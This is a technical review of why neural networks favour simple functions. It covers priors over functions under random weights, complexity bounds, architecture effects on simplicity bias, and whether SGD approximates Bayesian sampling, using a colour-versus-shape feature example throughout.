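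If changing the optimiser can change which of two features a network uses when both perfectly predict the label, no account based only on architecture and training data can be complete. This challenges the claim, common in accounts based on random weights, that the optimiser matters little. The effect seems to depend on how similar the features are in difficulty. Muon changed whether a network used a digit or a pixel, but in Yunis's experiment it did not make a network use the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit was far easier. An account that ignores the optimiser could still predict which feature a network uses when one is much easier than the other.

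## Why random weights mostly produce simple functions

One account that ignores the optimiser starts from the parameter-function map of an untrained network. If one draws the weights at random, some functions turn up more often than others, because more settings of the weights lead to them. The *prior over functions* is the probability of each one:

$$P(f) = \Pr_\theta\big(\text{the network with weights } \theta \text{ computes } f\big).$$

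The probability that random weights produce a given function depends on the architecture and on the distribution of the weights, but not on any training data. If simple functions take up most of the weight space, training will probably end at one of them unless the optimiser is biased towards other functions.

### A theorem for the perceptron

For the simplest kind of network, part of the prior has an exact formula. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) study a perceptron with no bias term and $n$ inputs that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

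There are $2^n$ possible input patterns. Let $t$ be the number of patterns to which the perceptron answers yes. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged, every value of $t$ from 0 to $2^n-1$ is equally likely:

$$P(t) = 2^{-n}.$$

The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. One can fill in the steps as follows.

1. Fix the sizes. Let $N$ be the set of weights that turn out negative, and let $W_N$ be their total size.
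2. Match each input pattern to a set of weights. A positive weight belongs to the set if its input is 1, and a negative weight belongs if its input is 0. The perceptron's sum is then the total size of this set minus $W_N$.
3. The perceptron therefore answers yes once for every set whose total size exceeds $W_N$. Since $N$ is itself one of the $2^n$ sets, $t$ is the number of sets that rank above $N$ in size.
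4. All the choices of signs are equally likely, so $N$ is equally likely to have any rank.

For example, with two weights of sizes 1 and 2, the four sets have totals 0, 1, 2 and 3. We get $t=0$ when both weights are negative, $t=1$ when only the larger is negative, $t=2$ when only the smaller is negative, and $t=3$ when neither is negative.

Only one function always outputs "no", so it receives all the probability for $t=0$, while many functions share the probability for an intermediate $t$. The table gives some values for seven inputs. The third row assumes weights drawn uniformly from an interval centred on zero.

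| Function of seven inputs | Probability |
|---|---|
| No to every pattern | 1 in 128 |
| Yes to exactly one pattern (seven such functions) | 1 in 896 each, on average |
| Copy one chosen input (seven such functions) | 1 in 645,120 each |
| Average over all functions this perceptron can compute | about 1 in 350 million |

The perceptron can compute only about 350 million of the $2^{128}$ functions of seven yes/no inputs. Among those it can compute, the function that always answers no is 2.7 million times as likely as the average. Comparing its probability with about $3\times10^{-39}$, the probability each function would have if all $2^{128}$ were equally likely, would exaggerate the bias, because the perceptron cannot compute most of them.

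Mingard and colleagues call this a bias towards low *entropy*. A function has high entropy if it outputs yes and no about equally often. They prove that in very wide networks the bias grows with every added ReLU layer, whatever the inputs are. In their experiments, giving the perceptron a random bias term also strengthened the bias towards low entropy.

The theorem doesn't predict whether the colour rule or the shape rule is more likely. Each rule assigns class 1 to half of the four combinations of colour and shape, so they have the same entropy. Any bias towards one of them has to come from differences among functions with the same $t$. Mingard and colleagues find such differences, but these differences depend on whether the weights come from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution, whereas the theorem holds for both.

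### Sampling a deeper network

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the prior of a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which can compute almost any function of seven yes/no inputs. They sampled up to $10^{10}$ settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

The frequencies followed a Zipf law, in which the $r$-th most frequent function has a probability of about $1/(89r)$. The formula has no adjustable constants, because 89 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. If it holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws are too few to measure a probability much below $10^{-10}$, so most of that range is an extrapolation.

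Their Lempel-Ziv measure of complexity cuts the string of a function's 128 outputs into pieces that each repeat as much earlier material as possible. The score is the number of pieces times $\log_2 128 = 7$, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. A constant string scores 7 by definition. A function that copies its last input produces the string 010101..., which needs three pieces and scores 21. A patternless string scores well over 100.

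Every function with a high probability had a low complexity score. The same held when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula they could find, or by how readily the output changed when they flipped inputs. In a rough check on images, they labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs using randomly weighted convolutional networks. The more probable labelings were also simpler, in that they changed less often between neighbouring inputs.

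The bias is more than a bias toward functions that give the same output for most inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on target functions that output 1 for exactly half of their inputs, so all the targets had the same entropy. Test error still rose with the target's Lempel-Ziv complexity.

One objection to these results is that the score depends on choices unrelated to the function, such as the order in which the inputs are listed. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect this order to have little effect as long as it is simple. Compression also misses some regularities that networks can learn. Some functions produced by random networks had the maximum Lempel-Ziv score, yet trained networks generalised better on them than on truly random functions. The prior therefore seems to favour some structure that this measure doesn't detect.

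### Where the complexity bound comes from

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived in 2018 from algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest descriptions of objects. Under this bound, a function can be probable only if it has a short description.

Suppose a program contains a description of the network and of the distribution of its weights. In principle it can calculate $P(f)$ for every function, then give each function a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. A standard code needs about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits for function $f$. The program and the codeword together are enough to produce $f$, so its Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ satisfies

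$$K(f) \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + c,$$

where $c$ is roughly the length of the program. Rearranging gives $P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$. The practical version replaces $K(f)$ with an estimate $\tilde K(f)$, such as the Lempel-Ziv score:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network and on the complexity measure, but not on the function. For this version to be useful, the parameter-function map has to meet five conditions:

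- The map is simple, so describing the network takes far fewer bits than describing a typical function.
- Many settings of the weights lead to each function.
- The number of possible functions is large.
- The map is nonlinear, because linear maps show no bias.
- The map doesn't mainly produce pseudorandom functions, which have short descriptions that a compressor cannot find.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that ordinary networks meet the first four conditions, and regard the fifth as the least understood. As evidence for the fifth, they report that they never saw a function with both a high probability and a high Lempel-Ziv score.

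The first condition is doubtful for the network they sampled. It becomes true as the number of inputs grows, but with seven inputs, listing a function's outputs describes it in about 128 bits. A program that builds the network and calculates all the probabilities is probably longer than that in any ordinary programming language. If so, the bound allows every function a probability of up to 1. Mingard and colleagues (2019) also note that the rigorous result covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large enough. The practical version works much better on small networks than the proof guarantees, and nobody fully understands why.

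The bound also doesn't show that a network is biased. If all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely, the bound would still hold, because no function needs many more than 128 bits. The perceptron theorem, however, proves that a bias exists.

### Simple functions that are rare

An upper bound prevents complex functions from being common, but it allows simple functions to be rare. Exclusive-or is an extreme example. It has a very short description, but a perceptron cannot compute it, so its probability is zero, which satisfies the bound. Copying one input is a milder example. It is about as simple as a rule can be, but the perceptron is 5,040 times less likely to compute it than to output "no" for every input.

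Functions whose probability is far below the bound can't take up much of the prior in total. Suppose for simplicity that $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the bound is $2^{-K}$, and consider all the functions whose probability is at least a million times smaller than that. There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so the ones at each level of complexity have a combined probability of at most about one in a million. With 128 levels, the total is at most about 1 in 8,000. A random draw therefore almost always gives a function whose probability is within a factor of a million of the bound.

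This reasoning applies to random draws before training. The training data may rule out all the common functions, leaving only functions that were rare to begin with, some of which may have probabilities far below the bound. Suppose the bound limits the colour rule to a probability of $2^{-20}$ and the shape rule to $2^{-30}$. The shape rule could still be more likely if the colour rule's actual probability were $2^{-40}$. Predicting which rule a network will use requires at least the ratio of their actual probabilities.

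The additive constant matters for the same reason. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and changing the language can change $K(f)$ by up to the number of bits needed to translate between the two. This change is negligible when comparing a rule with a table of a million random labels, but it may be larger than the difference in complexity between two short rules, such as classifying by colour and classifying by shape.

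### How strong the bias has to be

Even if each simple function is far more likely than each complex one, a random network may still compute a complex function, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions grows roughly as $2^K$, so the probability of drawing *some* function of complexity $K$ is roughly

$$P(K) \approx 2^K \times P(\text{one function of complexity } K).$$

The table compares three priors, using functions of complexity 20 and 120.

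| Probability of one function | How much likelier one simple function is than one complex one | How much likelier a draw is to be complex than simple |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $2^{-K}$ | $10^{30}$ times | equally likely |
| Proportional to $2^{-0.8K}$ | $10^{24}$ times | a million times |
| The same for all | equally likely | $10^{30}$ times |

In the second row, the prior favours each simple function by a factor of $10^{24}$, and almost every draw is complex anyway.

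In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 paper on seven-input networks, Mingard, Rees and colleagues found real networks that resemble the first two rows. They used ten-layer tanh networks and varied $\sigma_w$, the spread of the random weights. A small spread puts the network in an *ordered* regime, where similar inputs lead to similar outputs, and a large spread puts it in a *chaotic* regime, where each layer magnifies small differences between inputs. ReLU networks were unsuitable because their prior barely changes with $\sigma_w$.

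At $\sigma_w=1$, the probability $P(K)$ was nearly flat, so the bias toward simple functions almost exactly offset their scarcity. At $\sigma_w=8$, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that random networks nearly always computed one of them.

They then trained both networks until they fitted 64 of the 128 input patterns, using a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. On simple targets, the chaotic network made many more errors than the ordered one on the other 64 patterns. It typically learned a function more complex than the target, while the ordered network's most common solution was simpler. On very complex targets, both networks did badly.

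In another test, they discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a chosen limit on complexity. As the limit rose above the target's complexity, an unbiased learner got steadily worse, because the limit allowed many more functions that fitted the data. The ordered network changed little, because it hardly ever found the more complex functions.

Larger networks behaved similarly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, test error rose as Mingard and colleagues increased $\sigma_w$ or added tanh layers, and random networks with larger weights divided the images in more complex ways.

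Increasing $\sigma_w$ changes the prior, but it also makes the starting weights larger, which can hold back feature learning and could by itself hurt generalisation. Mingard and colleagues partly address this by combining the prior with the training data to predict the complexity of the functions that trained networks learn. Their predictions were close to what they observed.

The experiment is strong evidence about why large networks generalise at all, but weaker evidence about why they learn one simple rule rather than another. A rule that uses one input and a rule that uses a short combination of inputs are both exceptionally simple among the $2^{128}$ functions, and a prior that is nearly flat over complexity doesn't by itself show which of the two is more probable.

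### Architectures that favour complex functions

Teney and colleagues argue in *Neural Redshift* that each architecture is biased toward functions of a certain complexity. This level happens to be low for popular architectures, but simplicity bias is not inherent to neural networks. They drew random weights for many architectures with two inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions.

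| Choice of architecture | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU or similar activation functions | lower |
| Connections that skip layers | lower |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's values | lower |
| Number of units per layer | none |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions | higher, especially with large weights or many layers |
| Multiplying units' outputs together, as attention does | higher |

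Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, at any depth and with weights of any size. The networks could also compute complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights.

Depth can therefore make random networks either simpler or more complex. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that adding ReLU layers beyond the second made them simpler, in line with the 2019 theorem. Stacking wide ReLU layers makes the outputs for different inputs increasingly similar. Adding tanh layers with large weights makes the networks more complex, because these layers are chaotic and drive the outputs apart.

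The choice of activation function also mattered in a language model. Teney and colleagues gave an untrained GPT-2 random weights and a random first token, then let it generate 100 more tokens. The sequences were fairly compressible. ReLU units made them more compressible, while tanh or sine units made them less so.

To test whether the preferred complexity affects trained networks, Teney and colleagues used a task with repeating patterns. The inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label alternate faster. ReLU networks fitted the training data in all three versions but generalised only with the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised in all three once the researchers multiplied the inputs to the activation function by a suitable factor. Labels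 that alternated faster required a larger factor.

High complexity isn't useful in itself. Teney and colleagues also built a network whose random functions contain all frequencies equally, so they look like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs.

Teney and colleagues also tested which features trained networks learn. Each training image showed a digit next to a band of colour, and both the digit's value and the colour's intensity indicated the label, a number from 0 to 1. In the test images, only one of the two still matched the label. With a small factor, which makes random networks simple, trained networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units learned the colour more readily. They did best on the digit with an intermediate factor, and their accuracy on it fell again with a large one.

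This is what one would expect if the prior determined the choice, but the spectral-bias account predicts much the same, because changing the activation function changes the kernel as well as the prior, and so changes which frequencies gradient descent learns first. Another of their tests helps to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the initial function. They started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones, and the trained network was not complex, so the starting function alone doesn't explain the result.

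Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which the ReLU's bias toward simple functions is harmful. They represented the activation function as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out data.

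On ordinary image classification, the learned functions hardly improved on the ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GELU, a smooth version already in wide use. The gains were larger elsewhere:

- When networks had to predict the class of an image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, learned functions raised accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
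- On 16 datasets of ordinary tables, networks with ReLUs generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Small changes in an entry of a table, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly.
- On modular addition, networks with a learned function reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast. A single function learned from 22 arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy across them, compared with 19.9% for the ReLU.

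Teney and colleagues also trained networks on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, where ReLU networks again relied entirely on the digit. They learned one activation function to favour the digit and another to favour the photograph. Each made the network rely more on the intended image, with no other change to the network.

With enough training, the network shifted back from the photographs to relying mainly on the digit. This is hard to explain with a simple version of the random-weights account, in which the architecture determines which feature the network uses, because the architecture stayed the same while the feature it mainly relied on changed. It doesn't refute the account, since Teney and colleagues did not measure how likely the digit rule and the photograph rule were under the new prior. They selected the activation function using data in which only the photograph predicted the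 label, so the result shows that architecture can influence feature choice, but not that anyone could have predicted the influence from random weights.

### Whether simplicity explains generalisation

A preference for simple functions explains why networks generalise well only if simple functions themselves generalise well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that nobody has proved this. They discuss both the 2025 paper on tanh networks and the work on learned activation functions.

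Classical learning theory connects generalisation with the simplicity of a whole class of functions, where a class is simple if its members cannot fit arbitrary labels. If a function from such a class fits enough training data, it will probably do about as well on new data from the same source. This holds even if the individual functions are complex. For example, the guarantee applies to a class of ten long, patternless functions, because the class is so small. Conversely, the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single adjustable number, $\alpha$, but they can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points, so the class has unlimited capacity.

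Large neural networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so the class of functions they can represent is too rich for the classical guarantee. The newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the one function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this simplicity depends on the language used to describe functions, and that no comparable theorem connects it with accuracy on new data. The preference for simple functions is an assumption about which functions are likely to be correct, and calling it "Occam's razor" makes it look like an established principle.

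The closest thing to a counterexample is a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits the expected error using the prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply one to a learner that draws a function from the prior and keeps it only if it fits all $m$ training labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data, its expected error $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1},$$

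where $P(U)$ is the probability that a random draw fits all the labels. For a convolutional network and 10,000 MNIST images sorted into two classes, the bound was 13.4%, and the trained network's actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't extend to conflict inputs that are absent from that source.

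The MNIST figure implies that $P(U)$ is around $10^{-620}$. A prior that gave every labeling equal probability would make it $2^{-10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-3010}$, so the network's prior raises $P(U)$ by a factor of about $10^{2390}$.

The theorem is rigorous, but it involves no notion of simplicity. A prior that favoured complicated functions would give an equally good guarantee for labels that followed one of those functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about related bounds, which are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. The explanation still needs the assumption that real data suit the network's prior.

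They consider three defences of that assumption. The first is that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. The second is that people collect and classify data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. The third limits the assumption to particular domains, such as photographs. Results with learned activation functions support this third defence, since the ReLU's prior suits image classification better than tabular data or arithmetic. On all three accounts, deep learning succeeds partly because of the data it is applied to.

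To predict which rule the network will use, we don't need to know whether simple rules are more likely to be correct. The more serious problem is that a function's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. One could avoid this by defining the complexity of a function as $\log_2(1/P(f))$, the length of its codeword under the network's own prior, but then the claim that random networks favour simple functions would be true by definition. The claim is informative only if one measures complexity in some other way, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did with compression. Predicting which feature the network will use doesn't require a definition of simplicity, though, because one can compare the prior probabilities of the colour rule and the shape rule directly.

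## Stochastic gradient descent as an approximate Bayesian sampler

The prior probabilities of two rules predict which one a network will learn only if training preserves them. A Bayesian sampler would preserve them, because it draws weights at random and keeps only the draws that fit the training labels. The claim that SGD behaves like such a sampler can be about its process or its outcomes. The claim about the process is that the noise in SGD's steps keeps moving the weights until they are distributed like samples from a Bayesian posterior. The claim about outcomes is that SGD learns each function about as often as the sampler would, which could be true even if the claim about the process is false.

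### From noisy steps to a posterior over weights

Let $C(w)$ be the cross-entropy loss summed over all $N$ training examples, plus a weight-decay penalty. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior over the weights, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior density is proportional to $e^{-C(w)}$. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) connects this posterior to SGD.

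1. SGD estimates the gradient from a batch of $B$ examples, so each step contains a random error. With learning rate $\eta$, the step is $\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{N}(\nabla C + \text{error})$. If $F$ is the variance of the gradient between examples, the error has a variance of about $N^2F/B$.

2. Treat each step as lasting a short time $\eta/N$. The noise then adds variance to the weights at a rate of $gF$ per unit of time, where $g \approx \eta N/B$. Doubling the batch size halves the noise.

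3. Compare this with the *Langevin equation*, which physicists use for a particle that slides downhill while random collisions push it about. Its noise adds variance at the rate $2T$ in every direction, where $T$ is the temperature. SGD matches it with $T = gF/2$, provided that $F$ is the same in every direction and at every setting of the weights.

4. Find the long-run distribution $p(w)$. The slope carries probability downhill at the rate $-p\,\nabla C$, and the noise spreads it out at the rate $-T\,\nabla p$. In a steady state the two cancel, which gives

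$$p(w) \propto e^{-C(w)/T}.$$

At $T=1$ this is exactly the posterior. Smith and Le checked the formula for $g$ by training a small network on MNIST. The batch size with the best test accuracy grew in proportion to the learning rate and, for large enough training sets, to the number of examples. These results support the idea that $g$ controls the effect of the noise, but they don't show that the weights reach the long-run distribution.

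### How real training departs from the derivation

The temperature is rarely 1, because it depends on a learning rate and batch size that people choose for other reasons. Ordinary gradient descent uses all the data at every step, so it has no noise and its temperature is zero, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes.

The noise also has the wrong shape. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, work out the steady state of SGD near a minimum where the loss is quadratic. In the simplest case, the variance of the weights in direction $i$ is

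$$\frac{\eta F_i}{2B a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the curvature of the average loss and $F_i$ is the variance of the gradient in that direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 and another has a curvature of 100. The posterior is 100 times as spread out, in variance, along the gentle direction. SGD reproduces this ratio if the noise is equal in both directions. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, SGD spreads the weights equally along both. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, point out that the noise is in fact stronger in steeper directions.

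The quadratic approximation is doubtful because the minima of neural networks have many flat directions. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) drop this approximation and model SGD as diffusion through a porous material. In their experiments, the weights moved more slowly late in training than the Langevin equation predicts. They derive a local steady state that resembles a posterior at a different temperature, modified by how easily SGD can reach each region.

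The remaining condition is that SGD has enough time. Mandt and colleagues note that the time needed to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. They also say that their assumptions often fail early in training, when SGD is still searching for a minimum. This seriously limits how well their analysis can predict feature choice, since the networks in the earlier experiments often settled on the easy feature early.

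The noise in SGD can also disappear before the weights have had time to move around. Once a network fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so the gradient no longer varies between batches and SGD stops moving. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes the related mathematical point that letting training run forever and then reducing the noise to zero can give a different result from removing the noise first. For example, the final weights of the linear model with colour and shape inputs depend on their initial values when there is no noise, but a little noise and some weight decay would eventually remove that dependence.

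In the Langevin argument, the final distribution doesn't depend on the starting weights, and the prior comes from weight decay. The claim about outcomes, however, usually takes its prior over functions from the distribution of the starting weights. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) gives the variance of the weight-decay prior as the temperature divided by the weight-decay coefficient, so the two priors agree only if someone tunes the weight decay to match.

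### The posterior over functions

The claim about outcomes avoids these conditions by ignoring the path. Let $S$ be the training set, and let $P(S)$ be the total prior probability of all functions that fit it. The *posterior over functions* is

$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

for a function that fits every training label, and zero for any other function. The claim is that the probability of SGD ending at $f$, written $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$, is close to this value for every $f$.

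In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the claim by estimating both probabilities. They couldn't compare functions on all possible images, so they defined a function by the labels it gives to a small test set. With two classes and 100 test images, $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) functions fit the training data.

To estimate $P_{\text{SGD}}$, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks from different random starting weights. They stopped each run after the first epoch with perfect training accuracy, discarded runs that never reached it, and counted how often each pattern of predicted test labels appeared.

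### The Gaussian-process approximation

Direct sampling cannot give $P_B$ for 10,000 training images, because almost no random network fits them all. Mingard and colleagues instead used the fact that the outputs of a very wide network with random weights form a *Gaussian process*. The output on each image is the sum of many small contributions, so it follows a bell curve. The outputs on several images follow a joint bell curve, and the architecture determines how strongly they correlate. The kernel of this process, which differs from the neural tangent kernel, is the average product of the outputs on two images, taken over random weights.

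One can then condition on the training labels with ordinary algebra. Suppose the output on each image has variance 1, and a test image has a correlation of 0.9 with the only training image. If the output on the training image must be 1, the output on the test image has mean 0.9 and variance $1-0.9^2=0.19$, so it is positive 98% of the time. If the correlation were 0.2, it would be positive only 58% of the time.

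For squared error, Mingard and colleagues drew samples from this conditional distribution and converted each output to a label by its sign. For cross-entropy, they conditioned only on the training labels being correct. That calculation has no exact solution, and the approximation they used estimates relative probabilities better than absolute ones. They corrected for this by multiplying the estimates by a constant, which was 3.59 for a network trained on MNIST but about 115,000 for one trained on film reviews. The squared-error results are therefore the most reliable.

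### How closely the probabilities agreed

Their main example was a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained with squared error on 10,000 MNIST images to classify digits as even or odd.

- The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.
- The two methods found 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples.
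- A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and they were the same functions.
- For these common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average function has a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

A million runs cannot measure probabilities much below one in a million, so the direct comparison covers only about five orders of magnitude. For rarer functions, Mingard and colleagues could estimate only the Bayesian probability, which fell roughly exponentially with the number of test errors. They conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern.

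Agreement on hundreds of functions is also weaker evidence than the number suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that a few of the 100 images were much harder to classify than the rest, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a function is therefore roughly the product of separate probabilities for each image. If both methods misclassify the few hardest images about equally often, they will also produce most of the common functions with similar probabilities.

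The correlation held for fully connected and convolutional networks trained on clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. It also held for a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and for a small set of radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. In one convolutional network, SGD and the Gaussian process both found the same function more than 99% of the time.

Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel. The functions that the kernel method found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability. The kernel method missed some functions that both SGD and the Gaussian process found fairly often, and the researchers had not worked out why.

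The agreement was weaker when the training data did not favour a few functions as strongly. With 1,000 training images, the functions sampled from the Gaussian process accounted for about 40% of the probability of the functions found by the optimiser Adagrad. When 20% of the training labels were random, average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks'.

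Mingard and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this pattern and doesn't require a steady state. Every function has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If some functions fill vastly more of the weight space than others, their basins are probably larger too, even if the sizes don't match exactly. Mingard and colleagues compare this to evolution, in which random mutation tends to discover common RNA shapes before rare ones. The argument is strong when one function fills $10^{20}$ times as much space as another, but weak when it fills only three times as much.

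### What the optimiser still changes

The Bayesian prediction does not depend on the optimiser or batch size, but the trained networks varied with both. The figures below are for the MNIST network with the cross-entropy loss.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, four times the learning rate | 512 | 2.14% |
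| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

Raising the learning rate largely cancelled the effect of the larger batch, as expected if the amount of noise matters. But with squared-error loss, larger batches improved accuracy, so the effect also depends on the loss. Training with Adam for 64 more passes after the network fitted the data reduced the error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought the probabilities closer to the Bayesian ones.

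Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects because they are small next to a range of $10^{30}$. But an effect as small as a factor of ten between the colour rule and the shape rule can still determine which one the network usually learns.

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that the logarithm of the optimiser's probability is roughly $a$ times the logarithm of the Bayesian probability, where $a$ is close to 1 and usually at least 1. Training therefore tends to exaggerate the Bayesian preference. If $a$ were 1.5, Bayesian odds of 10 to 1 would become about 32 to 1.

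Sometimes the exaggeration is much stronger. Mingard trained tanh networks with large random weights on MNIST. At the largest weights, the average error was 41.0% for single samples from the Gaussian process but 9.8% for the trained networks. A majority vote over many samples gave nearly the same answers as the trained networks, which suggests that training finds something close to the average of the posterior rather than a random draw from it. Training of this kind would produce networks that use the likelier of two features almost every time, even if the Bayesian odds were only 2 to 1. That could help explain why the starting weights seemed not to affect which feature Shah and colleagues' networks used.

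### Whether the sampler leaves out feature learning

A common objection is that the Gaussian process describes networks that don't learn features. Under the scaling that produces it, conditioning an infinitely wide network on the training data changes the distribution of only the last layer's weights. Networks trained with SGD often develop useful internal features, so they may favour different functions from those the Gaussian process favours. The objection is stronger because SGD can learn features in infinitely wide networks that are scaled differently.

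Mingard replies that the Gaussian process only estimates how much of the weight space each function fills, so it doesn't have to describe how a trained network computes that function. One could draw the early layers at random, freeze them, draw the last layer, and keep the network only if it fits the data. Over many attempts, this gives the same distribution over functions as drawing all the layers at once. On this view, a narrow network needs feature learning to fit the data, because a few random features are not enough, but feature learning doesn't change which functions the network is biased toward.

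The argument about freezing layers is correct for random sampling, but it doesn't show that SGD chooses functions in the same way. The main evidence that it does comes from wide networks on easy tasks, where the early layers may hardly change. Mingard acknowledges in a later thesis that SGD and random sampling agree only if the weights in all but the last layer stay close to their starting values.

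The thesis also reports a disagreement on CIFAR-10, where a convolutional network and its Gaussian process had similar overall accuracy but misclassified different images. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, compared with about 5% for the trained network. Mingard attributes the difference to feature learning and concludes that the prior over functions is not sufficient to explain generalisation.

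Another experiment weakens the claim that features matter only for fitting the data, because learning them also improved generalisation. A convolutional network with frozen random features needed about 1,000 units in its last hidden layer to fit MNIST, and it reached 95% test accuracy. When SGD trained all the layers, 20 units were enough to fit the data, and test accuracy was close to 100%.

### A weaker claim about volume

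Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior, because of the shape of the noise and the time that mixing would take. They find it more plausible that SGD ends up in each low-loss region about as often as the region's share of the prior would suggest, even if it concentrates on the wrong weights within a region. This weaker claim is a form of the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that networks generalise because good solutions fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data.

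Scherlis and Belrose developed a way to measure the *local volume* around a trained network. Starting from the trained weights, they move in a random direction until the network's output probabilities have changed by a set amount, and record the distance $r$. In $n$ dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$ over all directions. With millions of weights, a few directions with very large $r$ dominate this average, and random sampling almost never finds them. They therefore sample more often from directions that appear flat and correct for the uneven sampling. To turn the volume into a probability, they weight it by the initialization distribution.

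For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random weights would land in this neighbourhood with a probability of about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The method tends to underestimate this probability, and the true value could be far from the estimate. The method also measures only the neighbourhood of a single setting of the weights, whereas $P(f)$ includes every setting that computes the function.

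To compare good and bad solutions, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each on CIFAR-10. They trained one to fit the training data but do badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, this network generalised worse and had a smaller local volume. Its volume had been larger earlier in training, before it began to overfit. The result is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but it doesn't show that SGD found either network because of its volume. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring how many starting points lead to each trained behaviour as a more direct test.

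### The odds between two label-perfect features

If the claim about outcomes were exactly right, it would give a simple prediction for two label-perfect features. The colour rule and the shape rule both fit the training data, so $P(S)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P_{\text{SGD}}(\text{colour}\mid S)}{P_{\text{SGD}}(\text{shape}\mid S)} = \frac{P(\text{colour})}{P(\text{shape})}.$$

Changing the optimiser, learning rate or batch size should not affect these odds, and neither should adding more red circles and blue squares.

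For example, if we draw both weights of the linear model with a colour input of scale 3 and a shape input of scale 1 from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the model computes the colour rule 39.8% of the time and the shape rule 10.2% of the time. The rest of the time it computes one of these rules with the classes swapped, which the training labels exclude. A Bayesian sampler that conditions on the labels would therefore choose colour in about 80% of runs.

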